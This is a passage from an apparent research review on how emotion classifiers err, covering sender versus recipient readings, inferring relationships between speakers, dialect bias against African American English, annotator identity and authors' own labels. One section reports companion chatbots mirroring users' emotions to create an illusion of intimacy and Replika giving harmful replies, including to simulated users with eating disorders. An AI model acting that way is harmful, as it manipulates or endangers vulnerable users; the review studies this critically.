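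They conclude that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly. The averages do show that recipients have no general tendency to read messages too negatively, but they are weak evidence of how accurately people read single messages. If one friend means a 9 and the recipient reads a 5, and another friend means a 5 and the recipient reads a 9, the averages match. The correlation between senders' and recipients' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. For the texts, the standard deviation of the difference between the two ratings works out at about 1.7 points, so misreadings of a point or two must have been common. Most of the messages were friendly, which tends to lower a correlation, but recipients clearly didn't always know what the sender had meant.

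The sample probably left out some of the worst misunderstandings. Recipients chose the messages themselves, and few people would choose one that had started an argument. They also had to ask the sender to take part, and only about half of the text senders and a sixth of the email senders took part.

Closeness made no measurable difference in the text study. But Pollmann and Roos tested whether less close friends read messages as more negative or more positive than intended, not whether they made larger errors. Larger errors in both directions would cancel out. The study also had no group of strangers for comparison. The researchers cite several earlier studies in which friends thought they understood each other better than strangers did, but didn't.

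A recipient's rating measures how the message came across to them, so it can't replace the sender's rating. It is the relevant rating when the question is whether the message hurt the recipient.

### Can a model work out the relationship?

A messaging company may know that two people are friends, but a program that receives a batch of text often lacks that information. It could first estimate the relationship and then use that estimate to interpret the emotion.

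*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and models can tell if two people already know each other. It uses 20-second clips from 96 recorded conversations, half between strangers and half between people who had met before. Every pair discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal whether they had met. The table shows the share of clips that people and models classified correctly. The group answer is the majority vote of everyone who judged a clip.

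| | One person | Group of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

No model working from a transcript did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing the voices helped, but the best audio model, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, strongly favoured the answer "strangers". It correctly identified 93.8% of the strangers but only 39.6% of the people who knew each other. The human raters were much more balanced between the two answers.

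Suppose a program in the invented example infers the relationship as accurately as that model and flags "you are so dumb" only when it classifies the speakers as strangers. It would mistake about 60% of the friends for strangers and wrongly flag 109 of their 180 harmless jokes. It would make about 306 errors in total, compared with 340 for a program that ignores the relationship and 180 for one given the correct relationship. It would therefore lose most of the benefit of knowing the relationship. A tool that used only text would gain even less.

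But the text in FriendBench is deliberately uninformative. People who know each other usually mention shared plans or acquaintances, and a longer conversation contains more of these clues. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 607 full conversations from the same collection of recordings. In 67.7% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini correctly identified from the transcript whether the speakers knew each other. Accuracy rose to 71.2% with the best of several methods, in which copies of the model compete and a judge eliminates the weaker answers.

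But 72.7% of the pairs did know each other, so a program that always answered "familiar" would have been more accurate. Because it would never recognise strangers, that program would score about 42% on macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight. GPT-5 mini scored 60% to 62%, so the transcripts do contain some information about the relationship.

The exact relationship was much harder to identify. GPT-5 mini was right for 42.6% of the pairs who knew each other, while always answering "friends" would have scored 62%. It recognised only 2 of the 102 conversations between relatives. A larger model, GPT-5.4, did worse, and its accuracy fell further with more reasoning. Newer models may do better, but the task is also difficult for people. Those who read the transcripts of a sample of 50 conversations identified the exact relationship 29.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GPT-5 mini.

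Classifiers trained specifically for this task on recorded speech have done better. In *DyShip*, Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) reported 87.8% accuracy in telling people who knew each other from strangers. They used the same collection of recordings and trained on about 580 hours of speech. By combining five classifiers, each using a different set of voice features, they also reached 89.0% in deciding whether two speakers were related. The second result is weaker despite the higher figure because, going by the counts of Guan and colleagues, about 83% of the test conversations were between unrelated people. Always answering "not related" would therefore have been only about six points less accurate.

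The 607 test conversations came from only 55 pairs of speakers, so all these figures are less certain than if each conversation had come from a different pair. Girard and colleagues balanced their clips by recording site so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising the sound of a room, but Sturges and colleagues describe no such step. A voice classifier also can't be used on text messages, however reliable it is.

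Inferring the relationship can also introduce bias. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested this by changing the names in 327 film conversations between a man and a woman and asking language models what the relationship was. The gender test used 271 conversations without words like "sir" or "father" that reveal a speaker's gender. The models recognised fewer of the romantic relationships when both names were men's or both were women's, although only the names had changed.

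The models also recognised fewer romantic relationships when at least one name was Asian. A likely reason is that they did not associate these names with a gender. The researchers could predict the gender of a Black or white name from the internal representations of one model, Llama 2, with over 95% accuracy, but that of an Asian name no better than chance. The model may therefore have been less likely to treat the conversation as one between a man and a woman.

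The models date from 2023, and the test contained no dialogue written for same-gender couples, who may talk differently. But the result shows how an error in identifying a relationship could cause an error in classifying emotion. If a program labels two husbands as colleagues, it may then label an affectionate insult as workplace hostility. The program would then make more errors for gay couples even if its emotion classifier treated men and women identically.

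### Conversations with AI companions

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which act as a user's friend or romantic partner, add another type of relationship. Researchers have mostly analysed conversations with them using emotion classifiers built for other purposes.

For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 conversations with chatbots from screenshots posted on Reddit. They scored each turn with a model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a dataset of individually labelled Reddit comments. The chatbots' scores tended to follow the users'. When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the chatbot's joy score in the next turn was about 0.1 higher on average. For anger, the increase was about 0.03. The chatbots scored higher than users for joy and optimism and lower for anger and disgust. Chu and colleagues describe this as emotional mirroring that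 can create an illusion of intimacy.

They warn that the classifier may have inherited biases from its training data, for example across dialects or demographic groups, but they don't test for them. Such biases could affect their main comparison, which is between users and chatbots. Users wrote short messages with words like "bro" and "wtf", while chatbots wrote more polished sentences and described smiles and blushes. If the classifier tends to mistake blunt slang for anger, it will overestimate the difference between users and chatbots even if it treats all users alike. Part of the mirroring could also come from repeated words. If a user writes "love" and the chatbot repeats it, both turns are likely to get a high score for love.

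Role-play is another difficulty. In one exchange, a user claims to have murdered the chatbot's family and the chatbot calls the user a monster. A classifier may correctly detect violence or anger, but the user may be bored or amused. Humour and entertainment were the most common theme in other users' replies to posts with harmful content. People also tend to share unusual conversations, so such exchanges are probably more common in the screenshots than in typical chats.

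Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated users instead of relying on shared screenshots. A language model played nine characters, including people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and exchanged 1,674 pairs of messages with Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. A GoEmotions model then labelled each message with its strongest emotion. It labelled 39.8% of Replika's messages as curiosity, 20.7% as caring, and less than 1% each as anger and disgust.

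Juneja and Lomidze take this as a sign that Replika has a narrow emotional range and rarely sets boundaries. That is plausible, but the method could make the range look narrower than it is. If a message expresses concern and ends with a question, the classifier may label it only as curiosity, so the concern is not counted. The users were also simulated, so nobody could report how a reply felt.

To detect harm, the researchers separately used a language model to classify each reply together with the message before it. By this measure, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, and the share reached 62.5% when characters with an eating disorder talked about ways to compensate for eating. A warm reply can be harmful if it encourages someone to skip meals, so an emotion score can't replace this check. Chu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort chatbots' replies to abusive or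 harmful messages into five types, such as playing along or refusing. Its labels matched human labels only 61.3% of the time, so automatic judgements need checking too.

### What an audit by relationship would need

None of these studies reports an affect model's errors separately for friends, partners, relatives, colleagues and strangers. Jurgens and colleagues come closest, but their results by relationship are about appropriateness rather than affect. Pollmann and Roos have ratings from both sender and recipient, but they didn't test a classifier.

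An audit could combine the two approaches. For each message, it would need:

- the text and the few messages before it
- the relationship, including how close the two people are and whether one has power over the other
- the sender's own account of the emotion felt and the emotion expressed
- the recipient's reading of the message
- labels from outsiders, some of whom know the relationship and some of whom don't

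The last item would show how much of the error comes from missing information. If outsiders label messages correctly once they know the relationship, developers could improve a classifier by giving it that information. If outsiders still get them wrong, the meaning may depend on shared history that no short description would capture. The audit should also record dialect, because an outsider reading a joke between two friends who speak AAE could misunderstand both the dialect and the relationship.

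An auditor would need many messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds anger in 10% of calm messages between strangers and 20% of those between friends. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, the auditor needs about 200 calm messages from each group. Detecting an equally large difference in missed anger takes about 200 angry messages from each. If one message in 20 is angry, the auditor would have to collect about 4,000 messages per relationship type, or 20,000 for five types. The real requirement would be higher, because several messages from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

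Private messages would be difficult to collect, because each belongs to two people and both should consent. People would probably be least willing to share angry exchanges. An auditor could reduce this problem by recruiting participants before they write the messages, then sampling at random from what they send and letting them withhold any message. Counting the withheld messages for each relationship type would at least show where the sample is likely to be incomplete.

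An easier test is possible for large language models. An auditor could give a model the same message several times, change only the stated relationship and compare the scores. Like other swap tests, this can't show which score is more accurate. But if "you are so dumb" gets the same anger score whether the sender is a best friend or a stranger, the model is probably ignoring the relationship even when told what it is.

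## Letting speakers of the dialect set the labels

If outsiders mistake friendly banter for anger, their labels make a classifier that makes the same mistake look accurate. Dorn and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 2025 study by having only AAE speakers label the tweets that contained a lot of AAE. They then compared classifier errors on those tweets with errors on tweets closer to General American English (GAE).

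They began with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014, all with coordinates. After they removed very short tweets and tweets with links, 2.7 million remained.

### Computing dialect density

Nobody had asked the people who wrote these tweets how they speak, so the researchers estimated it from the text. They started with a measure for recorded speech. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (Johnson, Everson and colleagues, 2022) defines dialect density as the number of AAE features of pronunciation and grammar in an utterance, divided by its number of words. Three features in 20 words give a density of 3/20 = 0.15. The paper's speakers averaged 0.04 on the Lower East Side of Manhattan and 0.19 in Princeville, North Carolina. Most of the Princeville figure came from pronunciation, which largely disappears in writing.

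*Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) also divides the number of features by the number of words. Dorn and colleagues use an average instead:

1. A program scores each tweet on 15 features. Some scores come from simple text searches, such as "ain't" and its variant spellings. Others need software that identifies parts of speech, for example to find "done" before a verb. Three depend on how predictable a language model finds the wording.
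2. The researchers rescale each feature so that its scores run from 0 to 1.
3. The average of the 15 scores is the tweet's dialect density.

A tweet with a score of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest has a density of 1/15, or 0.067. The researchers call a tweet AAE-dense if its density is 0.07 or above, and fewer than 15% of the tweets reach that level.

The choice of features affects the results. Dorn and colleagues added six to the original set, including two profanity features, the n-word and "-ass" as in "some random-ass bar", so tweets with these words are more likely to count as AAE-dense. The detectors also make mistakes. One rule for finding a missing "is" or "are" matches any pronoun directly before an adjective, including the one in "made me happy".

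Even so, density correlated at 0.68 with the African American share of the neighbourhood a tweet came from, and at −0.66 with the white share.

### The 875 labelled tweets

The researchers drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them AAE-dense. Three African American AAE speakers and nine people who do not speak AAE rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Four of the twelve raters co-wrote the study.

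Only the AAE speakers' ratings counted for the AAE-dense tweets, while everyone's counted for the others. Dorn and colleagues call the resulting labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a few people cannot speak for a whole community. Two AAE speakers rated 76% of the AAE-dense tweets and one rated the rest, while the other tweets had 3.4 raters on average. If one of two raters saw a strong emotion and the other saw none, the emotion counted as present.

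The AAE speakers agreed well on anger (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderately on joy (0.50) and disgust (0.48). The other annotators reached 0.50 on both anger and joy. Sadness was harder for the AAE speakers, accounting for 26 of the 47 cases in which they gave an AAE-dense tweet ratings at opposite extremes.

### Twice the false alarms for anger

Of the seven systems tested, a word list and two small language models did too badly to be worth comparing further. The other four were GPT-4o-mini, a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, a popular BERT-based model called SpanEmo, and Latimer, a version of GPT that its developers fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications to make it more inclusive.

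The first two columns of the table give precision and recall, averaged over emotions, for all tweets and then for the AAE-dense ones. The last two each give the ratio of an error rate on AAE-dense tweets to the same rate on the other tweets.

| Model | Precision, all → AAE-dense | Recall, all → AAE-dense | False anger | Missed joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
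| Latimer | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| RoBERTa | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 2.3 times | not given |
| SpanEmo | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

Average precision and recall alone would have revealed almost no bias. But SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of the calm AAE-dense tweets, compared with 25% of the calm tweets with little AAE. GPT-4o-mini, RoBERTa and Latimer also falsely detected disgust 2.3 to 2.9 times as often in AAE-dense tweets. The pattern reversed for joy, which GPT-4o-mini falsely detected 1.6 times as often in the tweets with less AAE.

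Ratios can make a small gap look large. GPT-4o-mini missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall, so its fourfold gap could mean that it missed about 4% in one half of the sample and 14% in the other. SpanEmo, by contrast, has one of the smallest ratios for false anger but by far the largest difference in percentage points.

Averages hide the gap partly because they combine emotions that a model finds too often with emotions it finds too rarely. Precision is also hard to compare between the two halves of the sample, because it depends on the share of tweets labelled angry. SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger was 25% in the half with less AAE, 60% in the AAE-dense half and 37% overall, so about two thirds of the tweets not labelled angry must have been in the half with less AAE. Together with SpanEmo's precision and recall for anger, this implies that roughly 47% of the AAE-dense tweets were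 labelled angry, compared with 12% of the others.

Suppose that SpanEmo finds 91% of the anger in both halves, its overall rate. Of 100 AAE-dense tweets, it would flag about 43 correctly and 32 incorrectly, a precision of 57%. Of 100 of the other tweets, it would flag 11 correctly and 22 incorrectly, a precision of 33%. Precision is higher for AAE even though a calm AAE-dense tweet is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

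By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate rises from about 7% to 21%. The sample contained about 210 calm AAE-dense tweets, enough to rule out sampling chance as the explanation for either gap.

### Swearing, grammar and prompts

To see which features of AAE go with which labels, Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each emotion and each annotator or model:

label = β₀ + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

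Each β estimates how much the label changes when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. The researchers averaged the absolute values of the statistically significant βs. For the n-word, the average was 0.17 for AAE speakers, 0.20 for models and 0.29 for the other annotators. For "-ass", it was 0.17, 0.24 and 0.21.

Dorn and colleagues conclude that profanity influences models and other annotators more than it influences AAE speakers. But the differences between models and AAE speakers are small, and averaging only the significant values makes them less reliable. In tweets with profanity, AAE speakers and other annotators differed significantly on sadness, disgust and love but not on anger. So it isn't clear that other annotators' reactions to profanity explain the false anger.

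Grammar had an effect too. For AAE speakers, the most influential feature was the completive "done", with an average of 0.29. They saw much less sadness in tweets that contained it (−0.47), but it made little difference to the other annotators (0.07). People who don't speak AAE may have missed what it conveyed.

Some of the prompts included solved examples, taken from tweets that the study's non-AAE-speaking authors had misunderstood, with explanations written by its AAE-speaking authors. Adding these examples changed average F1 by about a point at most, but the average can hide changes in individual emotions. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini's precision for anger rose from 0.65 to 0.73 and its recall fell from 0.84 to 0.76, which means it labeled fewer tweets as angry. The study doesn't report whether this narrowed the gap between dialects.

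Latimer's training narrowed the gap slightly. The ratio for false anger was 2.6, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini. For false disgust it was 2.3 instead of 2.9, and for missed joy 3.5 instead of 4.0. Dorn and colleagues take this as evidence that inclusive fine-tuning works. Without margins of error, the small difference for anger is weak evidence, and Latimer still falsely detected anger more than twice as often in AAE as in other text.

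### Anger by neighbourhood

Researchers have used emotion scores from tweets to map well-being across cities. To see what such a map would show in Los Angeles, Dorn and colleagues calculated how often each model found each emotion in each neighbourhood, then compared this with census data. The median correlations across models were:

| | African American share | White share |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.27 | −0.51 |
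| Joy | −0.10 | 0.27 |

The link with the African American share is weak. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods, and one of −0.10 for about 1%. The medians leave out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets to save money. They also include two of the models that did worst on the labelled sample.

The 2.7 million tweets also have no labels, so the correlations can't show how much of the extra anger is false. People in one area may have had more to be angry about, and a tweet's coordinates show where someone posted it, which may not be where they live.

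The labelled sample does show how such a pattern could arise without any difference in anger. Say 20% of tweets are angry in each of two neighbourhoods, but 40% of tweets are AAE-dense in the first and 10% in the second. If SpanEmo finds 90% of the real anger and has the false positive rates above, it flags 66% of AAE-dense tweets and 38% of the rest. It would therefore label 49% of tweets in the first neighbourhood as angry and 41% in the second. Collecting more tweets would make this false difference look more certain.

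### How the design could have shaped the gap

Different people labelled the two halves of the sample. This is the most obvious objection to the comparison, but it probably made the gap for anger look smaller. The AAE speakers saw more anger than the other annotators in both halves. If they alone had labelled everything, some of the false alarms on tweets with little AAE would have counted as correct, and the false-alarm rate for those tweets, already the lower of the two, would probably have fallen. If all twelve annotators had labelled everything, some AAE-dense tweets would have lost their anger labels, and the higher rate would probably have risen.

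Using the AAE speakers' labels could instead exaggerate the fourfold gap in missed joy. The AAE speakers also marked more joy than the other annotators, and if they noticed fainter joy, the classifier had more to miss. However, the two groups' joy labels did not differ significantly. In AAE-dense tweets, the AAE speakers marked less disgust than the others, so some disgust predictions count as false only if their labels are used rather than the outsiders'.

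Having so few AAE speakers creates two opposing errors. A single rater will sometimes miss real anger, so a correct detection by the classifier is counted as a false alarm, which raises the false alarm rate on AAE-dense tweets. The rule that one strong rating outweighs a rating of "absent" lowers that rate by adding anger labels, mostly to tweets with only two raters. Some annotators also knew the purpose of the study. If this had made the AAE speakers reluctant to call AAE tweets angry, they should have marked less anger than the other annotators, but they marked more.

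The difference in content is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The AAE-dense tweets seem to have contained about four times as much anger as the others, and profanity was one of the things that made a tweet count as AAE-dense. Even the calm ones may therefore have contained more swearing, complaints and mock insults, which would make them harder to classify. The gap is real for these tweets, but part of it could come from what people were writing about rather than from the dialect.

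The low cut-off of 0.05 applies only to SpanEmo and RoBERTa, and it inflates their false positives in both halves. A higher cut-off would reduce both rates and probably the 35-point difference between them, though their ratio could rise or fall. The cut-off can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o-mini, which outputs emotion labels directly without a cut-off, had the highest ratio of the four models.

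The age of the tweets could also affect the results in either direction. Annotators may have misjudged slang that was more than ten years old. Models have had years of later text to learn that slang from, so they could do worse on today's new expressions.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have run newer models on the same labelled tweets. The nearest follow-up, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), tested 19 language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAE, with the same content, and asked each model whether the message expressed anger.

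All 19 models answered yes more often for the AAE version. The average gap was 0.153, or about three more yes answers per 20 messages, and the gap was statistically significant in nine models. Dialect had a much larger effect than names did. In a separate experiment, 18 of the 19 models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 0.012.

These score gaps don't show which version the models got wrong. AAE speakers might find some of the AAE messages angrier too. The sample is also small, at twenty messages, and applying a list of dialect features to each one can pack in more AAE features than people normally write. But both versions of each message had the same content. The Los Angeles sample has labels from AAE speakers but lacks this control. Together, the two results make it hard to attribute the false anger to topic alone, and they suggest that the problem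 continued in models released after 2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and still need testing.

### How much the annotator's identity matters

Letting AAE speakers decide the final labels assumes that they read these tweets differently from other people. Most evidence on this concerns toxicity and hate speech rather than emotion.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had each of 6,822 posts about a group rated by three members of that group and three outsiders. The two sides reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to give higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Any two sets of three raters would disagree on some posts, so identity doesn't account for all of the 27.5%. The direction of the differences is better evidence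 that identity affects ratings, since random disagreement wouldn't favour one side.

Some studies find much smaller differences between groups of raters. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022) collected ratings of 25,500 news comments from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group. African American raters and the control group did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the comments overall, although African American raters were somewhat less likely to see insults and more likely to see threats. On 12.4% of comments, the two groups' average toxicity ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, but these differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Of these comments, 71% mentioned the identity groups, compared with about 50% of those where the averages matched.

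A small average difference can therefore hide large differences on particular texts. The same may be true of the results in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets themselves and only 8% to annotators' demographics and everything else.

Other apparent differences may come from individuals rather than groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had 262 people rate Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and found Black annotators gave ratings about 0.29 higher than white annotators. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one harsh rater adds about 50 high scores to their group's ratings. An analysis that treats these scores as independent will overstate the evidence for a group difference.

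Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the data with a separate term for each annotator's general harshness. They found no remaining effect of race or any other annotator characteristic by itself. Some combinations of annotator and text still had an effect, such as older annotators reacting more strongly to hateful words. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that race has no effect.

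The same criticism applies to Dorn and colleagues' comparison of annotators. They report that AAE speakers saw significantly more sadness, anger and fear than the others, but their test compares individual labels, and the AAE speakers' labels come from only three people. One or two of the three may tend to see more emotion in any tweet. The AAE speakers also saw more emotion in tweets with little AAE, which fits that explanation. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that annotators' demographics do not consistently explain their sentiment labels.

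This weakens the claim that AAE speakers as a group perceive more emotion, but there is still reason to ask them, because they know what the words and grammar mean. Knowing a dialect is different from having a particular racial identity, and most of these studies recorded only racial identity.

Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a study of 641 people, found that more conservative annotators and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. Two outsiders with the same background could therefore label the same post quite differently.

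### When members of a community disagree

Speakers of a dialect don't always agree on how to label a post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities about posts containing reclaimed slurs, which some members use among themselves without hostility. Six Black annotators judged posts with the n-word, and their agreement was 0.06, barely above chance. For the slurs aimed at them, agreement was 0.15 among LGBTQIA+ annotators and 0.21 among women. In interviews, annotators traced their views to personal history. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community is not enough to make someone's labels a gold standard.

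That seems to contradict Suvarna and colleagues' recommendation to use group members' labels as the gold standard for toxicity. It also contrasts with the agreement of 0.71 on anger among Dorn and colleagues' AAE speakers, probably partly because the annotators were answering different questions. Judging whether a post expresses anger mainly requires understanding it. People who understand a post equally well can still disagree about whether a slur is acceptable, because that also depends on their values.

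The second question is even harder when annotators don't know who wrote a post. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), six gender-queer annotators judged posts containing LGBTQ+ slurs. They considered 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not. The instructions contributed to this difference, because most of the listed kinds of harm applied only to authors outside the group. Still, annotators following the same rule can reach opposite conclusions about a post if they have to guess who wrote it.

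Asking the person who wrote the tweet would settle some of these cases, but that isn't possible for anonymous tweets from 2010 to 2014. An auditor can instead calculate a classifier's false positive rate separately against each of the three AAE speakers' labels. If SpanEmo's rates on AAE-dense tweets were 55%, 60% and 66%, the gap would not depend on whose reading is right. If they were 30%, 60% and 85%, a single figure of 60% would mostly reflect how the researchers combined three opinions. The same calculation with outsiders' labels would show how much of the gap depends on letting AAE speakers decide. Dorn and colleagues also collected outsiders' ratings of the AAE-dense tweets, but they don't report the models' error rates against them. They do report that for anger, joy and disgust, the models agreed more with the outsiders than with the AAE speakers.

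## Checking classifiers against what authors say they felt

Some researchers recruit people to label their own posts. Others use a platform where people attach a mood to what they write. Both treat the author's label, rather than a reader's, as the correct answer.

Replacing readers' labels with authors' labels matters most when readers and classifiers make the same mistakes. Authors' labels can expose these mistakes, which would count as correct if the classifier were tested against readers' labels.

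Readers do make the same mistakes as one another. Bagdon and colleagues, whose readers agreed with one another more than with the authors, combined three readers' labels by majority vote. If the readers' errors had been random, the vote would have cancelled out many of them, but F1 against the author's label rose only from .47 to .48. Readers often had the same wrong idea of what had happened to the author. F1 was .34 in the quarter of cases where a reader's description of the event was least like the author's, and .61 in the quarter where the descriptions were most alike.

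Some labels for an author's emotion come from readers rather than the author. For *EmoBank* (2022), crowd workers used a list of linguistic clues to rate the author's emotion in each text, and separately rated the emotion an average reader would feel.

### How well outsiders recover the author's label

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each person marked every emotion they believed their own posts expressed, choosing from the 27 GoEmotions categories and "neutral". The labels therefore record expressed emotion, which may differ from what the person felt.

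Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled each post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares each group's majority vote with the author's labels, using macro averages.

| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
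|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

On the full list, the models' lead over similar annotators came entirely from recall. The models tended to mark more emotions per post, which helps when the author has marked several, as happened in about 58% of these posts. Voting may also have put the human annotators at a disadvantage. If three people see the same good mood and call it joy, excitement and optimism, no label wins a majority and all three are lost. The models were more often unanimous, so they would have lost fewer labels.

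Annotators who shared the author's demographics did only slightly better than those who didn't. When the researchers compared individual annotators instead of majority votes, average F1 was 0.30 for similar annotators and 0.28 for different ones. They matched annotators to authors on age, gender and race together, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. Unlike Dorn and colleagues, they didn't match on dialect.

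Giving the models the author's age, gender and race made even less difference. F1 changed by a statistically significant amount, but its median stayed at 0.4.

Annotators and models did best when the author named the feeling, for example with "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post that said only "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove.", which its author had labeled as love, excitement and optimism. Replies from Reddit were also difficult, because the annotators couldn't see the conversation.

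The study shows that outsiders miss much of what authors mean to express. It had only 33 to 66 posts for each combination of age, gender and race, which is too few to tell reliably whether outsiders miss more for some groups than for others.

### Newer models and spoken monologues

The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Bagdon and colleagues tested a newer one, Qwen3-VL-8B, on posts whose authors had labelled them with six emotions. Without training on the task, it reached an F1 of .49, close to the .47 of individual readers. But Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, so this result is weak evidence of how well the best models would do.

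*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a competition dataset in which US service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words. The workers also rated their own valence (how positive they felt) and arousal (how calm or excited they were). The researchers gave GPT-5 some labelled examples, from the same writer where possible. Its predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple model built on BERT.

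GPT-5 did about as well on the essays alone (0.685 and 0.500), so it wasn't relying on the lists of feeling words. But people who answer a direct question about their feelings probably describe them more openly than people who post about their day. The strong result for arousal also came mostly from writers for whom GPT-5 had been given earlier examples. It could do worse on ordinary posts by new writers.

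Researchers have also tested recent models on forecasting how writers' feelings will change. Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for this task, and the system did worse than fine-tuned ones. A model that forecasts poorly may still recognise what a writer feels at the time of writing.

The clearest example of a model missing what its annotators miss comes from speech. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outside raters' labels for podcast clips, then tested the models on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own valence and arousal after speaking. The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set of ratings is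 consistently higher than the other.

For arousal, the speech model's agreement with outside raters was 0.48, but its agreement with the speakers was only 0.03. The outside raters did no better, as their average arousal ratings for each monologue had a −0.18 agreement with the speakers' ratings. For valence, the outside raters' agreement with the speakers was 0.35, and most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34. A test that used only the outside raters' labels would have missed the speech model's low agreement with the speakers on arousal.

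Valence was much easier to predict when the speaker talked about something personally important. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The same model's agreement with the speakers on valence was 0.8 for monologues rated 5 and near zero for those rated 1 and 2. Because the model judged both significance and valence, it may have given high significance ratings to monologues in which the speaker stated a feeling plainly. But two other language models that hadn't rated significance also did well on the monologues rated 5.

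### Men's and women's posts on TalkLife

The largest comparison with authors' own labels concerns gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from TalkLife, the peer-support app that Kim and colleagues used to study bullying. TalkLife users tag each post with one of 64 moods. The researchers chose 16 of these, such as "Lonely", "Furious" and "Excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative sentiment. They analysed 1,711,514 posts written between 2011 and 2019 by 146,883 people who gave their gender as male or female.

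A gap in either direction was plausible. Women are underrepresented in much training data, and machine learning often works less well for them. But women also tend to express emotion more openly, and men report more difficulty describing their feelings. Smirnov and colleagues pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses, methods and significance thresholds in advance. This made it harder to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

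They measured two kinds of error. A valence error occurs when a classifier calls a negative post positive or a positive post negative. A salience error occurs when it calls an emotional post neutral. Each rate leaves out the other kind of error. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 sad posts negative, 15 positive and 25 neutral, it makes 15 valence errors and 25 salience errors.

- The valence error is 15 ÷ (15 + 60) = 20%.
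- The salience error is 25 ÷ (25 + 60) = 29%.
- The total error is (15 + 25) ÷ 100 = 40%.

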